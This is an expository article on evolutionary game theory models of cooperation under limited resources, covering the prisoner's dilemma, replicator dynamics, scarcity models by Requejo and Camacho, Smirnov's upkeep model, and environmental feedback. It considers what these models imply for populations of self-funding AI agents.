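# Cooperation under limited resources: evolutionary models and what they imply for populations of AI agents

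## What cooperation, selection and a resource budget mean

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of how behaviours spread or die out in a population when the success of each depends on what others do. It took its present shape in the 1970s, when biologists used it to explain conflict between animals. Economists, sociologists and philosophers later applied it to human customs. It also bears on the newer question of whether AI agents will help or exploit one another if they must pay for their own computing and the successful ones multiply.

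An AI agent here is a program in which a large language model chooses actions over repeated steps. Engineers have begun to work out how one could support itself. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes a design in which the agent earns money online, pays for its own model calls, servers and storage, and rents more servers for copies of itself once its capital exceeds a set "replication budget". *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) reports working code for a narrower case, server software that buys its own hosting after a human sets up the first node. The test ran the unmodified code against replicas of the Bitcoin network and the server rental market, before any full-scale live deployment. Neither project settles how such agents would treat each other. The usual starting point for that question is a two-player game.

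### The prisoner's dilemma

Each player chooses whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table gives the payoff to the player whose choice is on the left.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

A player who defects earns 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Defecting therefore earns more whatever the other player does, and two players who both see this get 1 each when they could have had 3. Any game with payoffs in the same order is a prisoner's dilemma. Theorists usually also require that mutual cooperation earn more than taking turns exploiting each other, which holds here because taking turns averages 2.5.

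"Cooperate" can mean helping others or merely not stealing from them. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) defines a cooperator as someone who gives up an amount c so that another individual gains an amount b, and a defector as someone who gives up nothing and provides nothing. In other models, a cooperator provides nothing but doesn't steal, while a defector gives up c to take b from someone else. *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation* (Requejo-Martínez, 2013) shows that both versions are prisoner's dilemmas whenever b is larger than c and c is larger than zero. With b = 3 and c = 1, two helpers gain 2 each from an encounter, while two agents that leave each other alone gain nothing and only avoid the loss of 1 that two thieves would each suffer. For AI agents, the first kind of cooperation is roughly like lending computing time, and the second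 is like not hijacking it.

### From one game to a population

Fitness is the rate at which an agent, or its strategy, contributes copies to the future population. For software, it can be calculated from a resource budget. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), each model in a population has the same computing budget B. The model's own development uses C and each offspring uses a fixed R, so a working model can produce about (B − C)/R offspring. In most evolutionary models, payoffs in the game instead convert directly into fitness by assumption.

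The standard tool for following the population is the replicator equation. Write x for the share of cooperators, f_C for their average payoff and f̄ for the average payoff of the whole population. Then

dx/dt = x (f_C − f̄).

The cooperators' share grows in proportion to how much better they do than average, and shrinks if they do worse. Payoffs depend on who meets whom. The simplest assumption is a well-mixed population, in which every agent is equally likely to meet every other, so the chance of meeting a cooperator equals the cooperators' share, x.

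Suppose half the agents cooperate. A cooperator meets another cooperator half the time and earns 3, and meets a defector half the time and earns 0, for an average of 1.5. A defector earns 5 or 1 with equal chance, for an average of 3. The population average is 2.25. The equation gives 0.5 × (1.5 − 2.25) = −0.375, so the cooperators' share falls at a rate of 0.375 per unit of time. When the cooperators' share is x, cooperators average 3x and defectors average 1 + 4x, so defectors earn 1 + x more at every possible mixture.

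The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) also gives a version with separate generations, in which the cooperators' next share is their present share multiplied by f_C/f̄. If fitness comes from the game alone, cooperators fall from a half to a third of the population in one generation, then to 18 percent, then to 6 percent. A baseline fitness that everyone has regardless of the game slows this decline but does not reverse it. Selection steadily lowers the average payoff from 3, where everyone cooperates, towards 1, where nobody does.

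The equation has two limits that matter for small populations of programs. First, it includes no way for new strategies to arise, so a population with no defectors stays cooperative forever, although any defectors who do appear will spread. Theorists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if a population that has adopted it can resist a small invasion by another strategy, and in the plain prisoner's dilemma only defection is evolutionarily stable. Second, the equation describes very large populations. Among a hundred agents, chance has a large effect, and the descendants of a newcomer with no advantage still have a one in a hundred probability of taking over.

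### The standard routes to cooperation

Nowak concludes that selection in a well-mixed population cannot establish cooperation without an additional mechanism. He lists five such mechanisms, each with a condition on the giver's loss and the recipient's gain. The conditions are easiest to compare when these amounts are fixed, for example at a loss of 1 and a gain of 3.

Selection can favour helping kin when the recipient is likely to carry the same gene for helping. Under Hamilton's rule, the condition is r > c/b, where r is relatedness, the probability that the two share the gene. Here c/b is one third, so selection favours helping a brother (r = 1/2) but not a cousin (r = 1/8). An exact copy of a program would presumably have r = 1, so selection would favour any act that gains the recipient more than the helper loses.

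Repetition can sustain cooperation only if the probability that the same two individuals play another round exceeds c/b. The best-known strategy for this case is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, though a single accidental defection can set off a long run of retaliation. Reputation can sustain cooperation without a second meeting, because individuals learn through gossip how a stranger has treated others. For this to work, the probability of knowing a stranger's record must exceed c/b.

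Population structure helps because agents that interact only with their neighbours can form clusters of cooperators. For this to work, b/c must exceed the average number of neighbours, so at these stakes that average must be below three. Group selection relies on cooperative groups growing faster and splitting more often than selfish ones, even while defectors increase their share of every mixed group. Its condition is b/c > 1 + n/m, where n is the maximum group size and m is the number of groups, so with a maximum size of ten there must be more than five groups. This formula assumes that the game affects fitness only weakly and that groups rarely split.

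In all five mechanisms, the benefits of cooperation go to other cooperators more often than they would by chance. Their thresholds apply to helping. For refraining from theft, Requejo-Martínez derives a different threshold, r > 1 − c/b, where c is the thief's cost and b is what the thief takes. If c is one third of b, the threshold is two thirds, compared with one third for helping, so selection would favour robbing a full brother, whose relatedness is one half. Raising c lowers the threshold for refraining from theft.

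### Budgets, and three things called scarcity

None of those five conditions refers to limited resources. In *Scarcity may promote cooperation in populations of simple agents*, Requejo and Camacho (2013) point out that most models use limited resources only to explain why the population stays the same size. They then build a model in which shortage changes the payoffs themselves. More broadly, a resource budget is the stock of energy, tokens, memory or money that an agent draws on to act, compute, signal and reproduce.

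Energy, computation and signalling each have their own body of theory. An organism needs energy to stay alive, to attack or help others, and to divide. It needs computation to run a clever strategy. Theorists often measure this computation with a finite automaton, a simple model of a computer with a fixed number of internal states. Always defecting takes one state, and tit-for-tat takes two because it has to remember the partner's last move. Signalling uses resources to convince others. Receivers can believe a costly signal because a sender would lose more than it gained by sending it falsely. Biologists and economists can usually study these uses of resources one at a time, but a self-funding AI agent would pay for all three from the same budget, so any token it spent on checking a partner's honesty would be unavailable for earning or copying itself.

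"Scarcity" needs more care, since researchers use the word for at least three different changes.

One kind of scarcity is a fall in total inflow, the amount of resource that reaches the whole population. *Analytical models for well-mixed populations of cooperators and defectors under limiting resources* (Requejo and Camacho, 2012) assumes that the environment supplies a fixed total, which the agents share equally. If that total halves, the population eventually halves too, so each survivor receives as much as before. The proportions of cooperators and defectors settle where they would have without the fall. The economist Thomas Malthus used the same argument to say that extra food makes the population grow until the amount per head returns to its earlier level. The argument applies only once the population has settled. While it is still shrinking, each agent gets less, and a short experiment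 might cover only that period.

A fall in inflow per agent lasts only if something other than the resource fixes the population's size. In Requejo and Camacho's 2013 model, physical space could do this. In a computer experiment, the researcher normally does it by deciding how many agents to run. *The Energy Society* (2026) simulates AI agents that take on jobs to earn energy. It creates scarcity in this sense by cutting the number of jobs from 12 to 6 per round while keeping the same five agents.

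The remaining change is a rise in upkeep, the resources an agent must use up each round to stay active. *High Cost of Survival Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* (2025) models upkeep as an amount deducted after every round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the simplest version, any player whose payoff is less than the upkeep drops out. With the payoffs in the table above, an upkeep of 0.5 eliminates only a cooperator who has just met a defector. An upkeep of 2 also eliminates both members of a defecting pair. At 4, only a defector who has just met a cooperator survives.

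Lower inflow and higher upkeep both leave an agent with less, but they affect agents differently in the models. In Requejo and Camacho's model, cooperators and defectors receive resources from the environment at the same rate, so a cut in inflow affects everyone equally. When agents must cover upkeep from what they gain in encounters, that upkeep is hardest on whoever had the worst encounter. From here on, unqualified "scarcity" means low inflow per agent.

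### Selection, learning and deliberation

A population can become more cooperative, or less, through quite different processes, and evidence about one of them is weak evidence about the others.

Under selection, individuals keep their strategies, and the mix of strategies in the population changes only because some agents leave more descendants. Requejo and Camacho (2011), in *Coexistence of cooperators and defectors in well mixed populations*, for example, assume that strategies pass from parent to offspring and "cannot be modified by choice". Under learning, agents survive and switch strategies. The same mathematics can describe both processes. Suppose each agent occasionally compares its last payoff with that of another agent chosen at random and, if the other did better, adopts the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy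 cites a 1998 proof by Karl Schlag that this rule produces the replicator equation. This result is a large part of why a theory from biology is useful to economists.

Under other learning rules, an agent that knows all the strategies and their payoffs can adopt one that nobody is using, which an imitator cannot do. More sophisticated rules do not always produce better results. Some can let a strategy persist even though another does better in every situation, whereas the replicator equation eliminates such a strategy if every strategy is present at the start. In the two-strategy prisoner's dilemma, all of these rules lead to defection, as the replicator equation does.

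Deliberation means working out the consequences before acting. Foresight alone is not enough to produce cooperation, since a perfectly rational player in a single prisoner's dilemma also defects. But an agent that reasons ahead can try to change the game. It might see that a shared pool will run out and propose a limit, or offer a deposit that it loses if it cheats. Selection can favour such arrangements only after some agents have happened to adopt them and done well.

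These distinctions are less clear for AI agents. *Economy of Minds* (2026) describes a population in which wealthy agents serve as parents for slightly altered versions of themselves and agents with negative wealth are removed. This is selection, but the alterations are not random in the way mutations are, because they come from a prompt generator that may try to correct whatever made an agent go bankrupt. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, by contrast, selection acts on variation that comes from the models' own sampling errors. When agents in *The Energy Society* choose different jobs because fewer are available, the change comes from how those agents make decisions and does not predict which agents would multiply if the simulation let them.

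## The case that scarcity protects cooperators

Cooperators can survive selection without memory, kinship or reputation if defectors leave them too poor to be worth robbing. The physicists Rubén Requejo and Juan Camacho developed this idea in a series of models between 2011 and 2013. Their agents meet at random, cannot recognise one another and inherit a fixed strategy. When two agents meet, a defector spends some of its own resources to steal from the other, while a cooperator does nothing.

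### How theft stops paying

In Requejo and Camacho's January 2012 model, the environment supplies a constant total of resources, E_T, in portions that go to agents at random, regardless of strategy. An agent whose stock rises above a level E_s splits into two copies, each with half the stock. Agents die at random. When a defector meets another agent, it spends E_c of its own resources and steals up to E_r. A defector with less than E_c cannot attack. If the victim has less than E_r, the defector takes everything the victim has.

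Suppose E_s = 1000, E_r = 400 and E_c = 200. If every victim had at least 400, the payoffs would form a prisoner's dilemma:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0 | −400 |
| Defect | 200 | −200 |

A defector steals 400 from the other agent and uses up 200 in the attack, so defecting leaves it 200 better off than cooperating, whatever the other agent does. If both defect, the thefts cancel out and each loses 200.

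Many victims have less than 400, though. Write E_r′ for the amount a defector takes from a cooperator on average. Requejo and Camacho work out where E_r′ settles by tracking the resources that each group holds. Let N be the number of agents, ρ the share who cooperate, p the share of defectors who can afford to attack, and f the probability of death per encounter. Each agent receives E_0 = E_T/N on average. If Ē_C and Ē_D are the average stocks of cooperators and defectors, the cooperators' total holdings change, per cooperator, at the rate

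E_0 − f Ē_C − p E_r′ (1 − ρ),

and the defectors' holdings change, per defector, at the rate

E_0 − f Ē_D − p E_c + p E_r′ ρ.

The first term in each line is inflow, and the second is what dying agents take with them. Cooperators also lose what defectors steal. Defectors pay for their attacks and gain what they take from cooperators, while thefts from one another leave their group's total unchanged. In a steady population both rates are zero, and setting them equal gives

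p (E_r′ − E_c) = f (Ē_D − Ē_C).

If agents have many encounters in a lifetime, f is close to zero, and so is the right-hand side. The inflow always leaves some defectors able to attack, so p is not zero, and E_r′ must equal E_c. In the example, the average haul has fallen from 400 to 200. The dilemma is now neutral, because an agent gets 0 when it meets a cooperator and loses 200 when it meets a defector, whichever strategy it follows.

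The population returns to this point after a disturbance. If defectors become too common, they drain the cooperators until hauls fall below the cost of an attack, and defectors decline. Poorer cooperators also take longer to reach the splitting level, which helps defectors, so the balance holds only if defectors lose more from smaller hauls than they gain from slower splitting. They did in the simulations, over a wide range of costs and rewards.

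Other games can also settle at a mixture of strategies. In the snowdrift game, payoffs are fixed, and each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. Here the payoffs instead change until neither strategy has an advantage. Requejo-Martínez regards the result as an exception to the competitive exclusion principle, which holds that two species living in the same place on the same resources cannot coexist indefinitely. That description is open to question because the defectors also live partly off the cooperators, much as predators live off prey.

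### Estimating the cooperators' share

To estimate how many cooperators survive, Requejo and Camacho need to know how the average haul depends on cooperators' share of the population. They first suppose that almost everyone cooperates and that cooperators' stocks are spread evenly between 0 and E_s. A fraction E_r/E_s of victims then have less than E_r and lose everything they have, which is E_r/2 on average. The rest lose E_r, so the average haul is E_r − E_r²/(2E_s). In the example, 60 percent of victims lose the full 400 and the other 40 percent lose an average of 200, so the average haul is 320.

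With fewer cooperators, each of them meets defectors more often and has less to take. Requejo and Camacho assume that the haul falls in proportion to the cooperators' share, so that E_r′ = ρ (E_r − E_r²/2E_s). Setting this equal to the cost of an attack gives

ρ = E_c / (E_r − E_r²/2E_s).

In the example the share is 200/320, or 62.5 percent. If cooperators made up 80 percent of the population, the average haul would be 256 and defectors would spread. At 50 percent it would be 160, and defectors would lose 40 on each attack against a cooperator. If an attack cost more than 320, the formula would give a share above 100 percent, so cooperators would take over, even if the attack cost less than the 400 stolen.

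The estimate assumes that deaths are rare and that hauls follow the straight-line rule, which is a rough approximation. In one simulated case, with E_s = 1000, E_c = 300, E_r = 700 and a hundred interactions per death, the formula predicts 66 percent cooperators, but the population settled at 54 percent (5,380 of 9,960 agents). At that share, the straight-line rule gives an average haul of 246, less than the cost of 300, so the victims must have been richer than the rule allows. Requejo and Camacho found that a curve fitted the simulated hauls better and greatly improved the predictions.

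The evidence that a stable mixture exists is much stronger than the evidence for its exact composition. Four simulations with very different starting numbers ended with the same mixture. Even when deaths were as frequent as encounters, which is the opposite of what the derivation assumes, cooperators survived in some cases. With E_c = 660, cooperators coexisted with defectors whose theoretical profit per attack was 310, and displaced all the defectors when that profit was 10.

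Cooperators are less secure in small populations. In a simulation with 93 agents on average, cooperators made up 53 percent of the population, but their number typically varied by about eight. Requejo and Camacho then made the resource inflow rise and fall slowly. In one run, the population stayed at around 15 agents long enough for the cooperators to die out by chance.

### Total inflow and inflow per agent

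Simulations of the January 2012 model confirm that a fall in total inflow has no lasting effect on the cooperators' share. When Requejo and Camacho cut the total inflow, E_T, to a fifth partway through a simulation, the population also shrank to a fifth. Cooperators gained slightly, but only while the population was shrinking. When the inflow returned to its old level, defectors had a similar advantage while the population grew.

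A simplified version of the model, which Requejo and Camacho published in June 2012, makes the reason easier to see. Each agent has either one unit of resource or none, and an agent that already has a unit splits when it receives another. A defector with a unit attacks at rate α. It takes the victim's unit, if the victim has one, and loses its own unit with probability q, so it loses an average of q units per attack. If the total inflow and the number of each kind of agent all double, every term in the model's equations doubles too. Therefore, for any steady population, there is another steady population at twice the inflow that is twice as large and has the same proportions.

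The proportions depend instead on q and on how many attacks a defector with resources makes in an average lifetime. At q = 0.7, cooperators die out if that number is one and survive if it is ten. More attacks can help cooperators because defectors also attack one another, which leaves fewer of them with the resources to attack.

This would be the closer analogy for self-funding AI agents that copied themselves until their income no longer allowed it. It gives no reason to expect that lower total income would favour cooperators in the long run.

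The model that Requejo and Camacho published in 2013 uses the same simple agents but keeps the population constant. Each agent receives γ units of resource per unit of time, and the death rate f adjusts so that deaths equal births. Let c0 and c1 be the fractions of the population that are cooperators with no unit and with one unit, and let d0 and d1 be the same for defectors. The equations are

dc0/dt = α c1 d1 − γ c0 − f c0

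dc1/dt = −α c1 d1 + γ (c0 + c1) − f c1

dd1/dt = −α q d1 + α c1 d1 + γ (d0 + d1) − f d1

f = γ (c1 + d1) + α (1 − q)(c1 + d1) d1,

with d0 making up the rest of the population. The term α c1 d1 in the first two lines counts cooperators who lose their unit to a defector. In the third line, attack costs reduce the number of defectors with resources and thefts from cooperators increase it. The last line adds up the births, some from inflow and some from successful theft.

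Only two quantities affect the outcome, q and the ratio β = α/γ. The ratio is the number of attacks that a defector with resources would make in the time it takes an agent to receive one unit. Lower inflow per agent raises β. When β is low, defectors take over. Above a threshold of about

β = 1/q³

cooperators survive alongside them.

The threshold comes from working out whether a few cooperators could multiply in a population of defectors. Time is measured so that each agent receives one unit of resources per unit of time. When β is large, attacks use up nearly all of that inflow. A defector with resources uses βq per unit of time, so only about 1/(βq) of the population can have resources at any moment. Together these defectors attack each agent about 1/q times per unit of time. A cooperator therefore loses its unit about 1/q times as fast as it gains one, so when q is small it has a unit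 about a fraction q of the time. It reproduces only if a new unit arrives while it has one, so its birth rate is about q.

The defectors' birth rate is 1/(βq²), the sum of 1/(βq) from inflow and (1 − q)/(βq²) from theft. Deaths must match births in a population made up almost entirely of defectors, so this is also everyone's death rate. Cooperators increase if q > 1/(βq²), or equivalently β > 1/q³.

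For q = 0.5, the approximation gives a threshold of 8, and Requejo and Camacho's numerical solution gives 7.58. The match is worse when attacks use up a lot of the attacker's resources. At q = 0.8, the approximation gives about 2, while the full equations give about 1.1.

Scarcity hurts both strategies, but it hurts defectors more. For a few cooperators among defectors at q = 0.5, the equations give these birth rates per agent, measured over the time an agent takes to receive one unit.

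| β | Cooperators' birth rate | Defectors' birth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| 7.58 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 15 | 0.42 | 0.25 |

As the inflow of resources falls, defectors spend a larger share of what they receive on attacks. Their victims, who include other defectors, often have nothing to take. Cooperators use no resources on attacks, so they can outgrow defectors even while losing most of what they receive.

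Their gains are limited, however. At q = 0.5 and above the threshold, the cooperators' share in the equations is 0.53 × (1 − 7.58/β). They make up 26 percent of the population at twice the threshold and never exceed 53 percent, however scarce resources become. Theft also remains a major problem. Attack costs consume 54 percent of all inflow at β = 2, where cooperators cannot survive, and 89 percent at the threshold and every higher value of β.

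Requejo and Camacho cite experiments in which cooperative strains of yeast and of the bacterium *E. coli* survived at low glucose concentrations in unstructured populations. These findings agree with the model's main result, but survival alone does not show that the model's mechanism was responsible. Requejo and Camacho suggest testing it in a chemostat, a vessel that lets experimenters control a culture's nutrient supply.

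### When resources also keep agents alive

Some resources, such as sugars, are necessary for survival as well as reproduction. Requejo and Camacho modelled this case first, in *Evolution of cooperation mediated by limiting resources* (2011). In their model, agents continually use up resources to stay alive, and they die when they run out. Cooperators can take over the entire population under these conditions.

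Requejo and Camacho's simplified version again gives each agent one unit or none. An agent with nothing dies if a defector attacks it or when it next needs a unit for upkeep. Total inflow again determines only the size of the population, while the cost of an attack largely determines which side wins. Defectors take over when q is below 0.62, cooperators take over when it is above 0.72, and the two can coexist only between those values. In the more detailed simulations from 2011, one side always eliminated the other. The outcome is probably sharper than in the 2013 model because a defector that has used its last unit is now close to death, whereas in the 2013 model it waits for more resources and attacks again.

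In this version, higher upkeep hurts cooperators when q is between 0.62 and 0.72 and does not change who wins outside that range. At q = 0.65, cooperators survive only if the attack rate α is more than about 5 times r, the rate at which agents use up resources to stay alive. Raising upkeep from a tenth to a quarter of the attack rate would eliminate them.

### High upkeep and short exploitation

Upkeep has a very different effect when agents play repeatedly with the same partner. In *High Cost of Survival Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation*, published in *Games* in January 2025, the political scientist Oleg Smirnov considers agents that either always cooperate or always defect. If an agent's payoff does not cover its upkeep, it drops out, and its partner has nobody to play with in the remaining rounds.

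The table below applies this rule to ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Upkeep determines who stays in the game but does not reduce the totals. The last column gives the share of the population that cooperators must exceed to spread under random pairing.

| Upkeep per round | Each of two cooperators | Cooperator paired with defector | Defector paired with cooperator | Each of two defectors | Share cooperators need |
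|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 | 50 | 10 | They never spread |
| 0.5 | 30 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 29% |
| 2 | 30 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 4% |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | They never spread |

Without upkeep, a defector exploits its partner for all ten rounds. With an upkeep of 0.5 or 2, the defector can exploit its partner for only one round and earns 5, while two cooperators earn 30 each. At an upkeep of 4, every game ends after one round, so it becomes a single prisoner's dilemma. Higher upkeep therefore helps cooperation only within a range. It protects cooperation as a strategy, although the individual cooperators who meet defectors are the first to be eliminated.

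Smirnov also covers cases in which a low payoff makes survival less likely without ruling it out. Let R be the payoff for mutual cooperation and T the payoff for exploiting a cooperator. If x is the expected number of rounds that two cooperators play together and z is the expected number that a defector plays with a cooperator, a cooperative population can resist a few defectors when

x/z > T/R.

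With the payoffs above, mutual cooperation must last at least 1.67 times as long as exploitation. Suppose a game has at most ten rounds and each of two cooperators has a 95 percent chance of surviving each round. They play 6.6 rounds together on average. If a defector always survives and its victim has a 50 percent chance of surviving each round, exploitation lasts 2 rounds on average and the condition holds. If the victim's chance of survival is 90 percent, exploitation lasts 6.5 rounds on average and the condition fails.

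This is a condition for cooperation to persist once it is common. In the simple case where victims always drop out after one round, a population of defectors can also resist a few cooperators, since a cooperator who meets a defector always earns less than another defector would. Smirnov's illustrated simulation had 1,000 agents, 30 percent of them cooperators at the start, and ran for 18 generations with up to four rounds per pair and payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1. Defectors took over when upkeep was 1. When it was 2, defectors gained ground at first, but cooperators later predominated. Smirnov reports the same pattern for other starting proportions. Agents survive slightly more easily in the simulation than in the equations, because they die only when their accumulated balance falls below zero.

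Smirnov extends the argument to groups. Suppose cooperating costs c, each other cooperator provides a benefit b, and there are A other cooperators. A cooperative group can resist a defector if b/c > 1/(A(α₀ − α₁)), where α₀ and α₁ are the expected durations of cooperation with no defectors and with one (not attack rates). With four other cooperators and a defector who shortens cooperation by a tenth of a round, b must be more than 2.5 times c. The condition is easier to meet when a single defection puts the whole group's survival at risk.

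In the peer-review record of *High Cost of Survival Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation*, an anonymous reviewer asked what a defector lives on after its victim is gone, since it might die too if it earns nothing. Smirnov replied that the payoff the defector has already gained still counts towards reproduction, and that cooperation evolves even if that payoff isn't counted. That answers the objection, because a defector that got nothing for its first attack would do even worse.

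A defector would do much better if it could find another victim. At an upkeep of 2, a defector that met a new cooperator every round would earn 50 over ten rounds, compared with 30 for a cooperator in a lasting pair. The model rules out switching partners by giving each agent only one per generation. So its result is more relevant to long partnerships than to open markets, where an agent that ruins one trading partner can move on to the next.

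### What kind of cooperation survives

Smirnov's cooperators provide benefits to their partners, while those of Requejo and Camacho only refrain from stealing. Requejo, writing as Requejo-Martínez, distinguishes altruists, who spend resources to help others, from parasites, who spend resources to take from others, and free-riders, who do neither. In these terms, the cooperators that survive in the models of 2011 to 2013 are free-riders living among parasites. The same passive agent would count as a defector if its neighbours were altruists.

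Requejo-Martínez defends calling such agents cooperators. He defines one strategy as more cooperative than another if others do better when they meet it, and he requires that a cooperative act not reduce the recipient's fitness. Under this definition, peace counts as a social good. Other definitions are stricter. Bergmüller and colleagues (2007), whom he quotes, define cooperation as an interaction that brings net benefits to everyone involved. Two agents who leave each other alone don't meet that definition, because they gain nothing from doing so.

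Whether the result extends to helping matters more than the choice of word, and there is little reason to think it does. Scarcity protects passive agents by making theft unprofitable, but it does not reward an agent that gives resources away. In Requejo-Martínez's own three-strategy game, which has no resource limits, an altruist always earns less than a free-rider in the same population, by exactly the cost of helping. With benefits of 2 and costs of 1 for both helping and stealing, parasites eventually take over any population that contains all three strategies. Altruists and free-riders persist in appreciable numbers only if mutation keeps reintroducing them, and they do best when helping has a low cost and stealing has a high one. An altruist added to the scarcity models would presumably face the same disadvantage against passive agents.

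Fixed strategies are a more serious limitation if the agents can think. In Requejo and Camacho's 2013 model, defectors attack at the same rate however poor their victims are. If they reduced their attack rate in proportion to the inflow, β and the cooperators' share would not change. They could also choose their targets. At q = 0.5, only 45 percent of cooperators in the mixed population have anything to steal. A defector that could identify them would gain a full unit from each attack and spend half a unit on average, so attacking cooperators would be profitable again. Bacteria may be unable to identify them, but an LLM agent could if it saw other agents' balances.

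Restraint could also help defectors in the survival-cost model. A reviewer compared the agents to a virus and its host, since a virus that kills its host too quickly loses the chance to spread. Smirnov accepts the comparison and leaves "moderate" defection to future work. A defector that left its partner just enough to cover upkeep could exploit it for the whole game. High upkeep would limit how much such a defector could take each round.

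## The case that the outcome depends on how depletion changes the payoffs

In Requejo and Camacho's models, agents live on an inflow of resources that they cannot increase or reduce. Many shared resources, however, change with use. Heavy fishing, for example, leaves fewer fish for next year, which changes how much a boat gains from fishing heavily. When agents' actions affect the resource in ways that change their later payoffs, scarcity has no fixed effect on cooperation.

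Brown and Taddei (2007), in *The Durability of Public Goods Changes the Dynamics*, studied an early case in which a public good lasts, so payoffs depend on past cooperators as well as present ones. They found that changing how long the good lasts can turn one kind of game into another. Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016, PNAS) developed a more general model in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*.

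### A game that changes as agents play it

Here, cooperators restore a shared environment and defectors degrade it. The state of the environment, n, runs from 0 (depleted) to 1 (replete). In the simplest example, agents play a prisoner's dilemma when the environment is replete, and the two strategies swap payoffs when it is depleted.

| | Depleted, other cooperates | Depleted, other defects | Replete, other cooperates | Replete, other defects |
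|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

When the resource level n is between 0 (depleted) and 1 (replete), each payoff is a weighted average, (1 − n) times its depleted value plus n times its replete value. At n = 0.5, both strategies earn 4 against a cooperator and 0.5 against a defector, so neither has an advantage.

Two equations describe how the cooperators' share, x, and the environment change together:

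ε dx/dt = x (1 − x)(f_C − f_D)

dn/dt = n (1 − n)(θx − (1 − x))

The first equation is the replicator equation, written in terms of the difference between the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors. A small ε means strategies change quickly compared with the environment. In the second equation, θ is the rate at which cooperators restore the environment divided by the rate at which defectors degrade it, and the factor n(1 − n) keeps n between 0 and 1. With the payoffs above, f_C − f_D equals (1 + x)(1 − 2n), so cooperators become more common when the environment is less than half full and less common when it is more than half full.

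The environment is steady when restoration balances damage, θx = 1 − x, which gives

x = 1/(1 + θ).

If cooperators restore the environment twice as fast as defectors degrade it (θ = 2), the environment is steady when one third of the population cooperates. This share does not depend on payoffs, so a larger reward for cooperating can leave the resource in better condition but does not raise the share of cooperators at the balance point. The share is lower when cooperators restore the environment faster, because fewer of them can offset the damage.

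A population that starts away from the balance point cycles around it. Cooperators spread when the resource is depleted, and they restore it. Defectors then invade and deplete it until cooperation has the higher payoff again. With these symmetric payoffs, the cycles stay the same size, and cooperators average one third of the population over each cycle.

In this example, two cooperators oddly earn more in a depleted environment (5) than in a replete one (3). Weitz and colleagues then consider less artificial payoffs, and there the outcome depends on how large the differences between the payoffs are.

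### When the system settles, cycles or collapses

The outcome depends on how much an agent gains from each of four changes in strategy, which Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay (2020) name in *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*. An agent "leads a gold rush" if it starts to exploit a rich environment while others show restraint, and follows one if others are already exploiting it. It leads an "environmental movement" if it starts to show restraint in a poor environment while others exploit it, and follows one if others already show restraint. The table gives the gain from each change in three of Weitz and colleagues' examples.

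| Gain from switching | Symmetric payoffs | Second example | Third example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead a gold rush | 2 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Follow a gold rush | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Lead an environmental movement | 1 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Follow an environmental movement | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Result | Loops of constant size | Growing cycles | Settles |

When all four gains are positive, the result depends on whether the product of the two gains from following is larger than the product of the two gains from leading. If it is larger, the swings grow, and if it is smaller, they die away. Strong gains from following make agents switch to whichever strategy is already common, so the population overshoots. In the second example, the products are 0.375 for following and 0.125 for leading, so the swings grow. In the third, they are 1.5 and 2.85, and the population settles at one third cooperators with the environment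 about 40 percent full.

As the cycles grow, the system gets closer to its extremes and spends longer near each one. Weitz and colleagues call this an oscillating tragedy of the commons. A rare strategy never fully disappears in their equations, but it probably would in a population of a hundred agents. If the last cooperator disappeared while the environment was depleted, no agent would be left to restore it.

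Whether the resource can recover depends on the assumption that, in the depleted environment, an agent surrounded by defectors gains by cooperating. Without that gain, the resource collapses from any starting mix of cooperators and defectors, even if agents would gain by cooperating once others did. Cooperators may restore the environment once, but defectors then invade and degrade it, and no agent gains by being the first to switch back.

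A positive gain from leading still does not guarantee recovery. Suppose that in the depleted environment, cooperating has the higher payoff when others defect but not when others cooperate, as in the snowdrift game. The depleted game then has an equilibrium mix of cooperators and defectors, and the environment recovers only if the share of cooperators in that mix is above 1/(1 + θ). In one example θ is 0.2, so the threshold is 83 percent. The equilibrium share is 75 percent, so the resource stays depleted. When Weitz and colleagues raise a cooperator's payoff against a defector from 4 to 9, the equilibrium share in the depleted game rises to 89 percent. The environment then recovers to about a fifth of its full state, and the cooperators' share falls back to 83 percent.

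Cooperation can have an advantage in a depleted environment. Weitz and colleagues mention that bacteria that make a nutrient available to their neighbours may have an advantage when that nutrient is scarce, and that parents' incentives to vaccinate change after an outbreak. But they assume such an advantage in their model rather than deriving it, and they also assume that an almost exhausted environment can recover.

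### Resources that renew themselves

In Weitz and colleagues' model, the environment changes only because agents change it. If more than a third of agents always cooperated at θ = 2, it would keep improving until it was full. Tilman and colleagues instead consider resources with dynamics of their own, such as fish that breed or pollution that decays. For a pollutant, with time scaled suitably, the equation for environmental quality is simply

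dn/dt = ε (x − n).

Environmental quality now follows the cooperators' share after a delay, and ε sets how fast it follows. Cycles still require the gains from following to outweigh the gains from leading, but they also require a slow environment. If the gains are 2 for leading a gold rush, 1 for following one, 1 for leading an environmental movement and 3 for following one, the balance point has 58 percent cooperators. Solving the equations near that point shows that the system settles there unless ε is below about 0.065. When the environment responds faster than that, it corrects each swing before the population overshoots.

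Weitz and colleagues found that speed makes no difference to whether cycles occur. Tilman and colleagues explain the disagreement by treating the environment as many parts, each of which changes state once the cooperators' share passes a threshold. The earlier result holds only if every part has exactly the same threshold. Speed also matters in a spatial prisoner's dilemma where each place has its own resource. *Coevolutionary game dynamics with localized environmental resource feedback* (2024) reports that oscillation in this game gives way to a steady state once resources update quickly enough.

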